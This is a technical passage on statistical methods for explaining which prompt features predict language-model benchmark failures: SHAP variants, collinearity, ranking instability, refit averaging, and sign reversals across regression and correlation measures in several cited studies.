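TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for trees without going through every set of features. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). For 400 trees with eight leaves each and a depth of three, that is on the order of 29,000 operations per item. With 24 features, the full formula would involve 16.8 million sets.

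TreeSHAP has two variants. The interventional variant fills in unknown features from a reference set of items. The path-dependent variant follows both branches whenever a tree splits on an unknown feature, and weights each branch by the share of training items that took it. This weighting captures only some of the correlation between features, and Aas and colleagues found that the path-dependent variant could be a highly inaccurate approximation to conditional SHAP.

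The eight rows reveal a further problem. The tree in the first calculation could split on steps first and then on length, or the other way round, with the same predictions either way. For item 7, the SHAP values in percentage points are:

| Version | Steps | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +29.2 | −20.8 |
| Conditional | +16.7 | −8.3 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on steps first | +20.8 | −12.5 |
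| Path-dependent, tree splits on length first | +25.0 | −16.7 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 8.3 points, but the path-dependent values change with the internal layout of the tree, which is unrelated to the language model and doesn't affect the predictions.

Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it evaluates the failure predictor on prompts that never occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Drawing the two independently produces licensed drivers who are too young to drive. In the running example with a correlation of 0.9, about 95% of six-step prompts have between 203 and 377 words. If we draw the length of a six-step prompt from the whole benchmark, about 55% of the draws fall outside that range.

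This is harmless for a logistic regression, because its equation is linear everywhere. A tree model was trained on few or no items in these regions, so its output there depends on where the nearest splits happened to fall. Two tree models that agree on every real prompt can therefore have different interventional SHAP values. Because each version of SHAP has a weakness and the versions give different values, Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper name the version it used.

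### SHAP and suppressors

Suppressors are difficult for both versions of SHAP. In the earlier example of inflated step counts, length had an effect size of 0 but a coefficient of −0.47. Mean absolute interventional SHAP is 0.62 for steps and 0.37 for length. Conditional SHAP reduces the value for length to 0.15 but not to 0, because length still improves the prediction when it enters last, even though it contributes nothing when it enters first.

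Wilming and colleagues proved that, in their general two-feature problem, a suppressor gets credit whether the value function fills in unknown features independently or conditionally. They also examined value functions based on R², the share of variation in the outcome that the features predict. One of these, which refits the model for every set of features, also credits the suppressor. The same happens if the analyst divides the ROC-AUC among the features. Steps alone give 0.638, length alone gives 0.5, and both together give 0.671, so length receives half of the gain from adding it to steps, or about 0.017.

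The other version fits one model with all the features and splits the model's R² among them, giving each feature a share equal to its coefficient times its correlation with the outcome. A suppressor has no correlation with the outcome, so its share is zero. Wilming and colleagues consider this appropriate for their problem, but it gives odd results elsewhere. In the running example at a correlation of 0.9, it would assign 140% of the explained variation to steps and −40% to length, because length has a positive effect size and a negative coefficient.

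Haufe and colleagues use a more extreme case to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. One measurement equals the outcome minus some noise, and a second records that noise. The best model adds the two and recovers the outcome perfectly. Its output is unrelated to the noise, yet half of its weight is on the noise measurement. Interventional SHAP would credit that measurement on every item where it differs from its average. Prompt length could therefore have a large SHAP value even if the failure predictor uses it only to remove noise from another input property.

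### Overlapping features in PHRBench

Researchers often give a failure predictor several versions of the same property, and SHAP then divides the property's importance among them. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests whether language models recover from false statements in their prompts. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, and each appears with several false statements added. A response counts as a recovery if it corrects the false statement and reaches the right answer.

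The study measured 24 features of each prompt and used boosted trees to predict how likely the prompt was to produce a recovery. On questions the trees had not seen, the predictor's ROC-AUC was 0.847. Because it predicts success, a positive SHAP value means that recovery is more likely. These are the features with the largest shares of the total mean absolute SHAP, along with the remaining length feature:

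| Feature | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Total prompt length | 20.75% |
| Length of the answer options | 8.78% |
| Length of the question | 8.76% |
| Number of entities mentioned | 7.93% |
| Violation of a rule of the field | 7.40% |
| Length of the false statement | 3.40% |

Total prompt length is the sum of the lengths of the question, the false statement and the answer options, so any one of the four length features can be calculated from the other three. An ordinary logistic regression has no unique solution with such features, and the software would normally drop one or report a problem. Boosted trees and SHAP produce a ranking without any warning.

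The way SHAP divides credit between the total prompt length and the lengths of its three parts is partly arbitrary. A predictor that adds up the three part lengths makes the same predictions for every real prompt as one that uses the total directly. Yet interventional SHAP would give all the credit to the parts for the first predictor and all of it to the total for the second. It would also have to evaluate impossible prompts, such as one whose question is longer than the whole prompt.

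Together the four features account for 41.7% of the total, twice the share of prompt length alone. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features, which here means adding up the four SHAP values for each prompt before taking the absolute value. The group's share can't exceed 41.7%, and would be smaller if the four values sometimes have opposite signs, but it would no longer depend on how the trees divided the credit among the four features.

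Interactions depend on how the failure predictor combines its features, so they can be weak even when the features vary together in the data. For example, a predictor that adds word count and token count has no interaction between them, even though the two columns are almost the same. *PHRBENCH* takes the weak interactions it found as a sign that its features capture largely complementary information, but this doesn't follow. The strongest interaction, at 0.020, was between question length and total prompt length, which includes the question.

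## When does agreement with SHAP count as confirmation?

Suppose a logistic regression ranks the number of reasoning steps above prompt length, and SHAP values give the same order. This agreement is stronger evidence for the ranking the less likely SHAP was to agree if the ranking were wrong. If SHAP always agrees with the regression, its agreement doesn't change the odds that the ranking is correct. If it agrees with correct rankings 90% of the time and with wrong ones 30% of the time, its agreement triples those odds.

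### Three ways to run the check

The weakest check is to compute SHAP values for the regression itself. Each value is a coefficient multiplied by the item's distance from the mean for that property, so agreement is almost certain. The check might expose a mislabelled column in a results table, but any mistake in the fitted equation would also affect the SHAP values.

It is better to fit boosted trees to the same items and compute SHAP values for the trees. If the regression ranked length low only because length has a U-shaped effect, the trees can show this. But both models learn from the same passes and failures, so if the failed prompts in this sample happen to be unusually short, both will probably pick up the coincidence.

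The strongest check fits the trees to new items from the same source, where the coincidence is unlikely to recur.

| Possible error in the ranking | SHAP on the same regression | Trees, same items | Trees, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curve or interaction that the regression can't represent | Missed | Detectable | Detectable |
| A coincidence in the sample | Missed | Mostly missed | Detectable |
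| A biased grader or a badly measured feature | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An unrecorded cause of failure | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the running example with 400 items and a correlation of 0.9, length gets a coefficient with the wrong sign in about one sample in eight. If a second sample of 400 is equally reliable, both will give the wrong sign only about one time in 64.

If the supply of items is fixed, setting some aside as new items leaves fewer for each regression. With 800 items in total, a single regression gets the sign wrong about one time in 19. If the items are split in half and a regression is fitted to each half, both regressions get the sign wrong less often than that, but they give opposite signs about 22% of the time.

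New items don't help with the last two rows of the table. If the grader wrongly fails long answers, answer length will predict failure in every model fitted to its grades.

### Matching predictions with different explanations

The general evidence on how often different types of model agree comes from data such as medical and credit records, not from tables of language model failures. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared SHAP values on the test items that all five models labelled the same way, about 68% of the total. For each item and pair of models, the study calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the features in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

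Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average depended on the types of model:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Boosted trees and a random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Agreement averaged 0.676 overall between pairs of tree-based models, but 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 87.6% of the tree–regression comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. Because regressions and tree-based models often disagree, close agreement between them provides some confirmation.

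However, these figures don't carry over directly to a failure analysis. Predictions counted as matching if they had the same label, even if one model gave that label a probability of 51% and the other 99%. On a benchmark where 5% of items fail, two failure predictors could match perfectly by labeling every item a pass, without having learned anything in common.

The study also compared rankings item by item, whereas an evaluator usually compares mean absolute SHAP values over a whole benchmark. It used TreeSHAP for the trees but KernelSHAP, a sampling method, for the regression, so some of the gap may come from how these methods fill in unknown features.

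### What a disagreement can reveal

Trees and a regression may disagree because the regression leaves out an interaction. Take the earlier example in which one standard deviation more of length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of failure in English and subtracts 0.5 in Russian. Now add an unrelated third feature, the number of reasoning steps, for which one standard deviation more adds 0.2. If steps and length are normally distributed, the two models would give:

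| Feature | Regression coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP on the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Length | about 0 | 0.20 |
| Language | about 0 | 0.20 |

The regression ranks steps first, and SHAP ranks them last. If the trees have learned the true pattern, the SHAP ranking is the better guide to what the model's failures depend on. The evaluator can test for an interaction between length and language by adding their product to the regression. If the added term improves predictions on new items, the disagreement reflects a real interaction. If it doesn't, the cause may be noise, a curved relationship between a feature and failure, or the two methods dividing credit differently between correlated features.

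Thackshanaramana proves that interactions make the SHAP rankings of trees and linear models differ even with unlimited data. In the study, the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 12.3% of comparisons for a banknote dataset with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856. This fits the theory, although the datasets differ in much more than their interactions.

The paper also states that the gap disappears when the features' effects are additive. This is too strong, because a U-shaped effect of length also makes the two rankings differ, even though it involves no interaction.

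### Why refits of the same model can disagree

In another test, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, on the same data with different random seeds. Across 20 datasets, the SHAP rankings of the refits had a correlation of 1.000. This suggests that rankings are stable when the model type stays the same.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) reached a different conclusion in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Fifty-two of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

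The two results are compatible. In the survey by Caraker and colleagues, each tree used a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. By default, XGBoost uses all of them, so changing the seed has no effect. Caraker and colleagues confirmed that 50 models trained this way with different seeds gave identical rankings. The correlation of 1.000 therefore compares identical models and couldn't have been lower.

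The instability doesn't come only from XGBoost's random settings. On a breast cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features, random subsampling during training made 67 pairs unstable. With subsampling turned off and each model trained on a different 80% of the patients, 45 pairs were unstable. An evaluator who collected a slightly different set of items could likewise get a different ranking.

### The impossibility proof

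Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have all of the following properties when refits disagree:

- **Faithful:** it matches the importance values of the fitted model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same whichever refit the analyst uses.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order.

Suppose one refit gives steps more importance than length, and another does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say steps. If the ranking is stable, it also puts steps first for the second refit. It then contradicts that refit, so it isn't faithful.

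The proof requires only two refits that disagree, and boosted trees easily produce them. When early trees split on one of two correlated features, they capture much of the signal the features share, so later trees gain less from splitting on the other. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and trees six levels deep, the favoured feature had about 1.9 times as many splits as the others in its correlated group.

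Correlation alone doesn't rule out such a ranking, although the paper's subtitle mentions only "collinearity". The features must also be similarly important. In the breast cancer data, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its flip rate was 2%. In a set of loan records with three correlated pairs, including one with a correlation of 0.86, no pair was unstable.

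The 68% figure also includes datasets with only one unstable pair, even if neither feature in that pair matters much. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. A table with nine features, like the one for BEAR-Bench, may therefore be less likely to contain an unstable pair than one with 90.

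### Averaging over refits

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the mean absolute SHAP values over 25 or more refits. In their simulations, this reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

The number of refits needed depends on the pair. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' mean absolute SHAP values, and σ the standard deviation of that gap across refits. Averaging M refits then gives the wrong order with a probability of about Φ(−√M × Δ/σ). Keeping this below 5% requires

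M ≥ 2.71 × (σ/Δ)².

25 refits are enough if the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. For the two size measurements in the breast cancer data, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives 120 refits. The measured flip rate for this pair was 44.8% with a single model and 29.8% with averages of 25. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but this is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models to draw from and every average of 50 would contain the same ones.

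If two features are equally important on average, no number of refits will settle their order. The analyst should report a tie in such cases, for example when the gap between the features is smaller than 1.96 × σ/√M. This leaves the ranking incomplete, but "length and steps are tied" is more accurate than an order that depends on the random seed.

Averaging over seeds removes only the randomness of the fitting. Every refit uses the same items, so any chance pattern in those items remains. To see how much the results depend on the sample, the analyst can refit on bootstrap samples, which are random draws of items with replacement. This also works for logistic regression, which normally has no seed to vary.

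### SHAP runs on a fixed model

SHAP values can vary even when the failure predictor stays the same, because much of the software estimates them from random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same models several times, each time filling in the unknown features from a different random sample of 100 rows.

For a neural network trained on a credit dataset of 45,000 rows, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The feature with the highest average importance ranked first in only 70.2% of runs, compared with 96% to 97% on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows.

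In the running example, small errors can change which property ranks first. Suppose steps and length are uncorrelated, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4, and a prompt is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on steps and 1.0 above on length. The exact SHAP values are 0.45 and 0.40. The mean of 100 random rows is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations, which shifts the two values by about 0.05 and 0.04. About one run in five would therefore rank length first for this prompt.

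Mean absolute SHAP is much less sensitive. In the same example, an error of 0.1 standard deviations changes it by only about 0.5%, because the shift raises the absolute value for some items and lowers it for others. For logistic regression and trees, the analyst can avoid this sampling. Thackshanaramana ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got the same values each time.

More repeatable SHAP values aren't always more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random rows with a small set of cluster averages. The values then varied much less between runs, but on the large credit dataset the top features often differed from those obtained with the full training data.

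### Recovering a known ranking

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong, which is hard to detect in real data because nobody knows the true ranking. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino avoided this problem by simulating datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and compared the rankings from SHAP and three other methods with the true order of the weights.

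Across 500 runs with independent features, the rankings were nearly perfect. With correlated features, the median rank correlation with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. Features among the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten. Most correlations between features were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, but some were much stronger. The simulation compared only these two conditions, so it doesn't show how accuracy declines as correlation rises.

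The result also depends on the definition of the truth. A correct univariate effect size would often do badly on this test because it doesn't hold the other features fixed, whereas the weights do.

For an evaluator, the most useful figure would be how often SHAP gives the same wrong ranking on different models. Cickovic and Serafino compare each ranking with the truth, not with the other models' rankings. Their results show that SHAP can give wrong rankings on several types of model, which is a reason not to treat those models as fully independent evidence.

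### Dropping features with small SHAP values

A feature can matter even when its coefficient and mean absolute SHAP value are both close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the data form a ring in two dimensions. The function's output clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly zero everywhere on the ring.

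A smaller example works in the same way. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are about mathematics, and all of those have medium length. The other half are about coding, and are equally split between short and long. A failure predictor gives these log-odds of failure:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −1 | 0 (never occurs) | +1 |
| Mathematics | +3 (never occurs) | 0 | −3 (never occurs) |

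The predictor gives short coding questions a 27% chance of failure and long ones 73%, so length clearly affects its output. Yet length has a SHAP value of zero for a long coding question, because SHAP averages the contribution of length over the two orders in which length and topic can enter. If length enters first, the topic is unknown, and the average output in log-odds is −1, halfway between +1 for coding and −3 for mathematics. The overall average is 0, so length contributes −1. If topic enters first, the average output for coding questions is 0, and adding length raises it to +1, so length contributes +1. The two contributions average to zero. Length also has a SHAP value of zero for short coding questions.

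The cancellation depends on the predictor's output for short or long mathematics questions, which never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling each column of the table separately before computing SHAP values, so that these combinations also appear among the explained items. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled items are short or long mathematics questions. Length has a SHAP value of +2 or −2 for each of them, so its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible shuffled combination, the predictor's output doesn't depend on that feature. A small mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data also limits how much the feature can affect the output.

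They had to construct their counterexample deliberately, and real boosted trees are unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine, since the trees have little or no data to guide their output for such combinations. A logistic regression can't cancel out a feature's SHAP values in this way, because a varying feature has SHAP values of zero only if its coefficient is zero.

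Even after shuffling, a small value describes only what the failure predictor uses, so it is still weak evidence against near-duplicates and rare properties.

### Beating the base rate on held-out items

SHAP values add up to the model's prediction whether or not that prediction is accurate. If someone randomly shuffled the pass and fail labels, boosted trees would fit the noise, and SHAP would still rank the features. A regression fitted to the same shuffled labels might produce a similar ranking, because both models would be fitting the same chance patterns in the data.

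An evaluator should interpret a SHAP ranking only if the failure predictor outperforms a base-rate predictor on held-out items, which are items not used to fit it. The base-rate predictor assigns every item the overall failure rate as its probability of failure, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a predictor when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, asked one language model to turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem and another to recover the expression from the text. Among the 12 models with downloadable weights, the average success rate was 9.4%, so a predictor that always predicted failure would be right about 91% of the time. Another predictor could have the same accuracy but rank the risks well by giving successful attempts lower probabilities of failure, and ROC-AUC would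 detect that difference.

Suau and colleagues fitted boosted trees to these attempts and computed each feature's share of the total SHAP importance. The trees predict success, so a negative direction means that failure is more likely:

| Feature | Share of total | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model writing the problem | 39.1% | + |
| Share of arithmetic words in the problem | 19.5% | + |
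| Size of the model reading the problem | 17.9% | + |
| Nesting depth of the expression | 9.2% | − |
| Number of operators | 7.8% | − |
| Amount of right-branching in the expression | 4.6% | − |
| Both models from the same family | 1.9% | + |

They also tested right-branching without SHAP, by comparing expressions of equal depth, and found an average rank correlation of −0.48 with accuracy. This supports the direction of the SHAP result and shows that a feature with a small share can still have a clear relation to failure. But the comparison used the same expressions, so it didn't test whether the result holds for new ones.

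Each of the 2,450 expressions in this table can appear with up to 144 pairs of models, so a random split of the rows would put the same expression in both the training and the test data. Holding out whole expressions would test the structural features properly. The size features describe only 12 models, so testing them requires holding out whole models.

The held-out set also has to be large enough to distinguish the predictor from guessing, which has a ROC-AUC of 0.5. Suppose a predictor has a ROC-AUC of 0.58, about the same as the weakest regression on BEAR-Bench, and the language model fails on a quarter of the items. With 100 held-out items, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.71, so the predictor may be no better than guessing. With 1,000 items, the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.62, and the predictor passes the minimum test.

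## What happens when studies of language models use more than one measure?

On BEAR-Bench, Chubarova and colleagues calculated all three measures from the same data. For each of 16 models, they correlated every feature with correctness, fitted a logistic regression on all nine features, and computed SHAP values for that regression. The same three properties ranked highest on all three measures, but their order depended on the measure. Other studies use two measures, or calculate one measure with and without the other features, and some of their results change sign.

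### Coefficients and correlations on BEAR-Bench

Chubarova and colleagues modelled correctness, so a negative number here means that failure is more likely:

| Feature | Mean coefficient | Models where significant | Mean correlation | Models where significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reference answer | −0.456 | 12 of 13 | −0.152 | 15 of 16 |
| Science document | −0.396 | 11 of 13 | −0.068 | 14 of 16 |
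| Russian | −0.353 | 11 of 13 | −0.119 | 14 of 16 |
| Contains figures | −0.163 | 11 of 13 | −0.067 | 10 of 16 |
| Reasoning steps | −0.157 | 5 of 13 | −0.047 | 4 of 16 |
| Length of question | +0.109 | 7 of 13 | +0.054 | 8 of 16 |
| Contains diagrams | −0.086 | 6 of 13 | −0.006 | 1 of 16 |
| Contains equations | +0.028 | 1 of 13 | −0.018 | 7 of 16 |
| Contains code | −0.015 | 0 of 13 | −0.005 | 1 of 16 |

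The science row's coefficient is almost six times its correlation, but this ratio overstates how much the two measures disagree. They are in different units, and they are averaged over different sets of models, because three of the 16 regressions didn't converge and the coefficient column leaves them out. Four of the 16 models did better on scientific documents than on business ones, and the coefficient column omits two of those four. For the 13 models it includes, the published accuracies imply a mean correlation for science of about −0.10 instead of −0.068.

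The accuracies also allow a comparison of single-feature and full-regression coefficients in the same units. When a yes-or-no feature is the only one in a logistic regression, its standardized coefficient is the difference in log-odds between the two groups of items, multiplied by the feature's standard deviation. Over the 13 models, this coefficient averages −0.20 for science and −0.28 for Russian. In the full regression, the coefficients are −0.40 and −0.35, so holding the other features fixed doubles the magnitude of the science coefficient and increases that of the Russian coefficient by about a quarter.

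The rise for Russian was predictable, because the Russian questions have the easier mix of documents. The same imbalance explains only a small part of the rise for science, since the correlation between science and Russian is just −0.10. If scientific questions had shorter reference answers, that would explain most of the rest. A correlation of about −0.36 between science and answer length would be enough, by the formula that links effect sizes to coefficients. A reader can't check this, because the paper lists how each feature correlates with correctness but not how the features correlate with each other.

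Correlation and regression gave different results for equations and diagrams. Equations had a significant correlation with correctness for seven models but a significant regression coefficient for only one. They appear almost exclusively in scientific documents, so their correlation probably reflects the type of document. Diagrams had a significant correlation for one model and a significant coefficient for six. An analyst who kept only features with significant correlations would have dropped diagrams before fitting the regression.

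None of the measures would detect an effect that changes as the number of reasoning steps grows. For several of the strongest models, accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of steps. Two smaller Qwen3-VL models lost accuracy mainly on questions with seven or more steps. A single slope per model averages over such patterns, which may be one reason reasoning steps rank so low.

### Why SHAP put answer length third

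Answer length had the largest mean coefficient, but science and Russian had higher SHAP rankings. Chubarova and colleagues calculated these SHAP values from the logistic regressions, so the difference in ranking can't reflect a nonlinear effect or an interaction that the regressions missed.

The shape of each feature's distribution could account for the change, because mean absolute SHAP multiplies the size of the standardized coefficient by a ratio that depends on this shape. The benchmark contains 468 scientific and 618 Russian items, so the expected values are:

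| Feature | Size of mean coefficient | Ratio | Expected mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science document | 0.396 | 1.00 | 0.395 |
| Russian | 0.353 | 0.97 | 0.343 |
| Answer length, if normally distributed | 0.456 | 0.80 | 0.364 |
| Answer length, if exponentially distributed | 0.456 | 0.74 | 0.336 |

If answer length were normally distributed, it would rank second. It ranks third only if its ratio is below 0.75, which requires a longer right tail. That is plausible because annotators had instructions to keep answers as brief as possible, for example a single number, so a few answers are probably much longer than the rest. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't give the distribution of answer lengths.

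Science has a second advantage when SHAP values are averaged over models, because their signs are removed before averaging, while coefficients keep theirs. In regressions on science alone, the 16 coefficients average −0.13 with their signs and 0.28 in absolute value, because the four models that did better on scientific documents cancel part of the effect in the signed average. Removing the signs does not increase the size of the average effect for Russian, since all 16 models did worse on Russian. A property can therefore have a high mean absolute SHAP value across models even if it makes some models fail more and others fail less.

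SHAP rankings also don't show how weak the leading features are, because a bar chart of SHAP values would look much the same if every association were three times as strong. The strongest mean correlation in the table is −0.152, for answer length. If a model fails half the items and the distributions are normal, this correlation means a random failed item has a longer reference answer than a random passed one about 59% of the time.

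### Three regressions that did not converge

Chubarova and colleagues attribute the three failures to converge mainly to the feature for code, which appears in about 0.5% of the pages, or roughly five items. If a model gets all five wrong or all five right, the feature has no finite coefficient, a problem called separation.

This can easily happen by chance. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 14.3% of all questions correctly, so it would get all five wrong about 46% of the time even if code made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B, the most accurate model on the benchmark, would get all five right about 24% of the time. Failure to converge is therefore almost no evidence of whether code makes questions harder.

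It did affect the averages, though, because the nearly empty column for code removed the most accurate model from the results for all nine features. The SHAP averages still include that model because Chubarova and colleagues calculated them with coefficients from scikit-learn, whose default penalty keeps coefficients finite. If they had dropped the column, both averages would have covered the same models. They did drop it when they compared models of different sizes.

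### Comparing three sizes of one model

That comparison covers three versions of Qwen3.5, which have 0.8, 27 and 397 billion parameters. The separate regressions gave these significant coefficients, with negative values again meaning more failure:

| Feature | 0.8B | 27B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| Length of question | −0.40 | +0.26 | not significant |
| Science document | not significant | −0.53 | −0.42 |
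| Contains figures | not significant | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Length of reference answer | not significant | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Reasoning steps | not significant | not significant | −0.27 |
| Contains diagrams | not significant | −0.17 | not significant |

A coefficient can be significant for one model and not for another even when the two coefficients are similar, so significance alone doesn't show that answer length matters for the two larger models but not for the smallest. Chubarova and colleagues therefore tested the differences between coefficients directly. They combined the rows for two models in one regression and let each feature have a different coefficient for the larger model. Because both models answered the same questions, they calculated standard errors that allowed the two rows for each question to be correlated.

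These tests found no significant difference for answer length, reasoning steps or diagrams. They found differences between the smallest model and the 27B model for question length, science, figures and equations. Question length, science and figures also differed between the smallest model and the 397B model. Between the two larger models, only the coefficient for Russian differed, with a p-value of 0.050.

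With eight features and three pairs of models, there were 24 tests. Of the eight reported differences, all but those for equations (p = 0.030) and Russian would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The coefficient for Russian is almost the same for the smallest model (−0.47) and the 27B model (−0.49), but the coefficient for question length changes sign. Long questions went with failure for the smallest model and with success for the 27B model. The average of +0.109 in the first table doesn't show this reversal. More unexplained variation in one model's failures doesn't fit these results, because it would shrink all of that model's coefficients together.

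### Reversed signs in 369,837 queries

Watson and colleagues report ordinal regression coefficients beside Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of raw values. Positive numbers mean a higher risk of hallucination. Of their 21 features (the 17 linguistic ones plus several counts), five have opposite signs on the two measures. One of these, domain specificity, is close to zero on both. The other four are:

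| Feature | Coefficient | Correlation | Adjusted difference in share of risky queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't fit the task format | −0.064 | +0.153 | +1.2 to +3.9 points |
| Subjectivity | −0.168 | +0.044 | not estimated |
| Contextual constraints, such as a date or place | +0.044 | −0.081 | 0.0 to +0.3 points |
| Height of grammatical tree | +0.011 | −0.149 | not estimated |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of these. The coefficient for poor fit has a z-statistic of −4.7, and the one for subjectivity −8.9. But the regression includes only the linguistic features. It leaves out the dataset each query came from and the task format (whether the model had to find the answer in a passage, choose from options or answer freely).

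A fuller regression includes both, but Watson and colleagues show its coefficients only in a plot. They also refitted the model 13 times, leaving out one dataset each time. In the text, they describe poor fit as increasing risk in these refits, which is the opposite of the direction in the table.

The last column comes from a separate adjustment. For each yes-or-no feature, Watson and colleagues estimated how likely a query was to have it, given the query's other features, dataset and task format. They compared queries with similar likelihoods, using weighting in one version and grouping in the other. In these comparisons, poor fit raised the share of risky queries by 1 to 4 points. Without the adjustment, the median predicted risk is 34 points higher for poor-fit queries than for the rest. The correlation therefore has the right sign but greatly exaggerates the difference between comparable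 queries, and the published coefficient has the wrong sign.

Contextual constraints made almost no difference after adjustment, so neither sign is worth interpreting. Too few queries with subjectivity were comparable to queries without it. The method doesn't cover numeric features such as tree height.

### Two measures of clauses with opposite signs

Clause complexity has a regression coefficient of +0.568, while the number of clauses has a coefficient of −0.262. Their correlations with risk also have opposite signs, at +0.155 and −0.272, so collinearity does not explain the difference in sign. The two measures apparently capture different things. GPT-4o judged whether a query had a complex structure, with several subordinate clauses, while a grammatical parser counted clauses.

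Longer inputs tend to have more clauses, and the input includes any passage supplied with the question. Only 8.0% of the questions that came with a passage were risky, compared with 44.5% of those the model had to answer freely without one. A long input with many clauses may therefore be safe because it contains the answer.

Risk rose with input length when the model answered freely and stayed low and flat when it had a passage. Over all queries, however, length has a correlation of −0.274 and a coefficient of −0.212, so both measures associate longer inputs with lower risk. This looks like Simpson's paradox, and comparing the two measures does not reveal it because neither takes task format into account.

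The published coefficients also mix two units. Those for yes-or-no features describe the change from "no" to "yes", while those for counts describe a change on a rescaled numeric column. If the counts are in standard deviations, putting all the features in the same units changes the ranking. Answerability has by far the largest published coefficient, at −1.106, but its standardized coefficient is only −0.28 because 93% of the queries are answerable. Lack of specificity then ranks first, at 0.33, and the coefficient for the number of clauses (−0.26) is almost as large as answerability's. This ranking is much closer to the ranking by correlation.

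The figures are useful for seeing how the measures behave. But all the answers came from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the figures are a poor guide to what makes current models hallucinate.

### One feature at a time, then all together

Ki and colleagues used the one-feature regressions as their main analysis and a joint regression as a check. Their 16 features describe the model's written reasoning, such as the share of steps that contribute to the final answer. An evaluator can't use them to flag a question before the model answers it, but the statistical problem is the same as for input properties.

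For each feature, they calculated how much the predicted accuracy changed between one standard deviation below the feature's mean and one above. In the joint regression, they varied one feature this way and left the others at their observed values. The strongest positive associations remained positive, including those for steps that contribute directly or indirectly to the answer. Reasoning that spent many steps restating the problem or expressing uncertainty was still generally associated with wrong answers. Most effects became smaller, and the effects of some features that describe types of step changed more substantially.

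Ki and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to overlap between features, which is probably part of the reason. The rescaling of logistic coefficients is much less of a concern, because they compared predicted accuracies instead of log-odds. But the joint regression also had a ridge penalty, which shrinks effects even when features don't overlap. The shrinkage may be considerable on AIME, the harder of their two mathematics benchmarks, because it has only 60 problems. Repeating the one-feature regressions with the same penalty would have shown how much of the reduction the penalty caused.

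The eight features for types of step have a further problem. Each is the share of steps with a particular label, such as planning, calculation or checking. If every step has exactly one label, the shares add up to 1, so the share of checking cannot rise while the other seven stay fixed. Regression with a ridge penalty still produces a coefficient for each share, but how the effect is divided among them is partly arbitrary. If one type were left out, each remaining coefficient would have a clear meaning, as a comparison with that type.

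A third test used the features to choose between answers. For each problem, Ki and colleagues generated 32 solutions and picked the one with the highest value on a given feature. These are results on AIME for one of their four models, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Rule for picking a solution | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 24.4% |
| Largest share of steps that contribute directly to the answer | 35.1% |
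| Closest in meaning to the English reasoning | 29.7% |
| Largest share of steps expressing uncertainty | 20.2% |
| Most steps | 18.6% |

This test compares solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it, whereas the regressions compare solutions across problems. The two methods gave different results for the number of steps, which had almost no association with accuracy in the one-feature regressions, even though picking the longest solution did worse than picking at random. One possible reason is that the rule selects the most extreme of 32 solutions, and a straight line through all the data may fit badly at the extremes.

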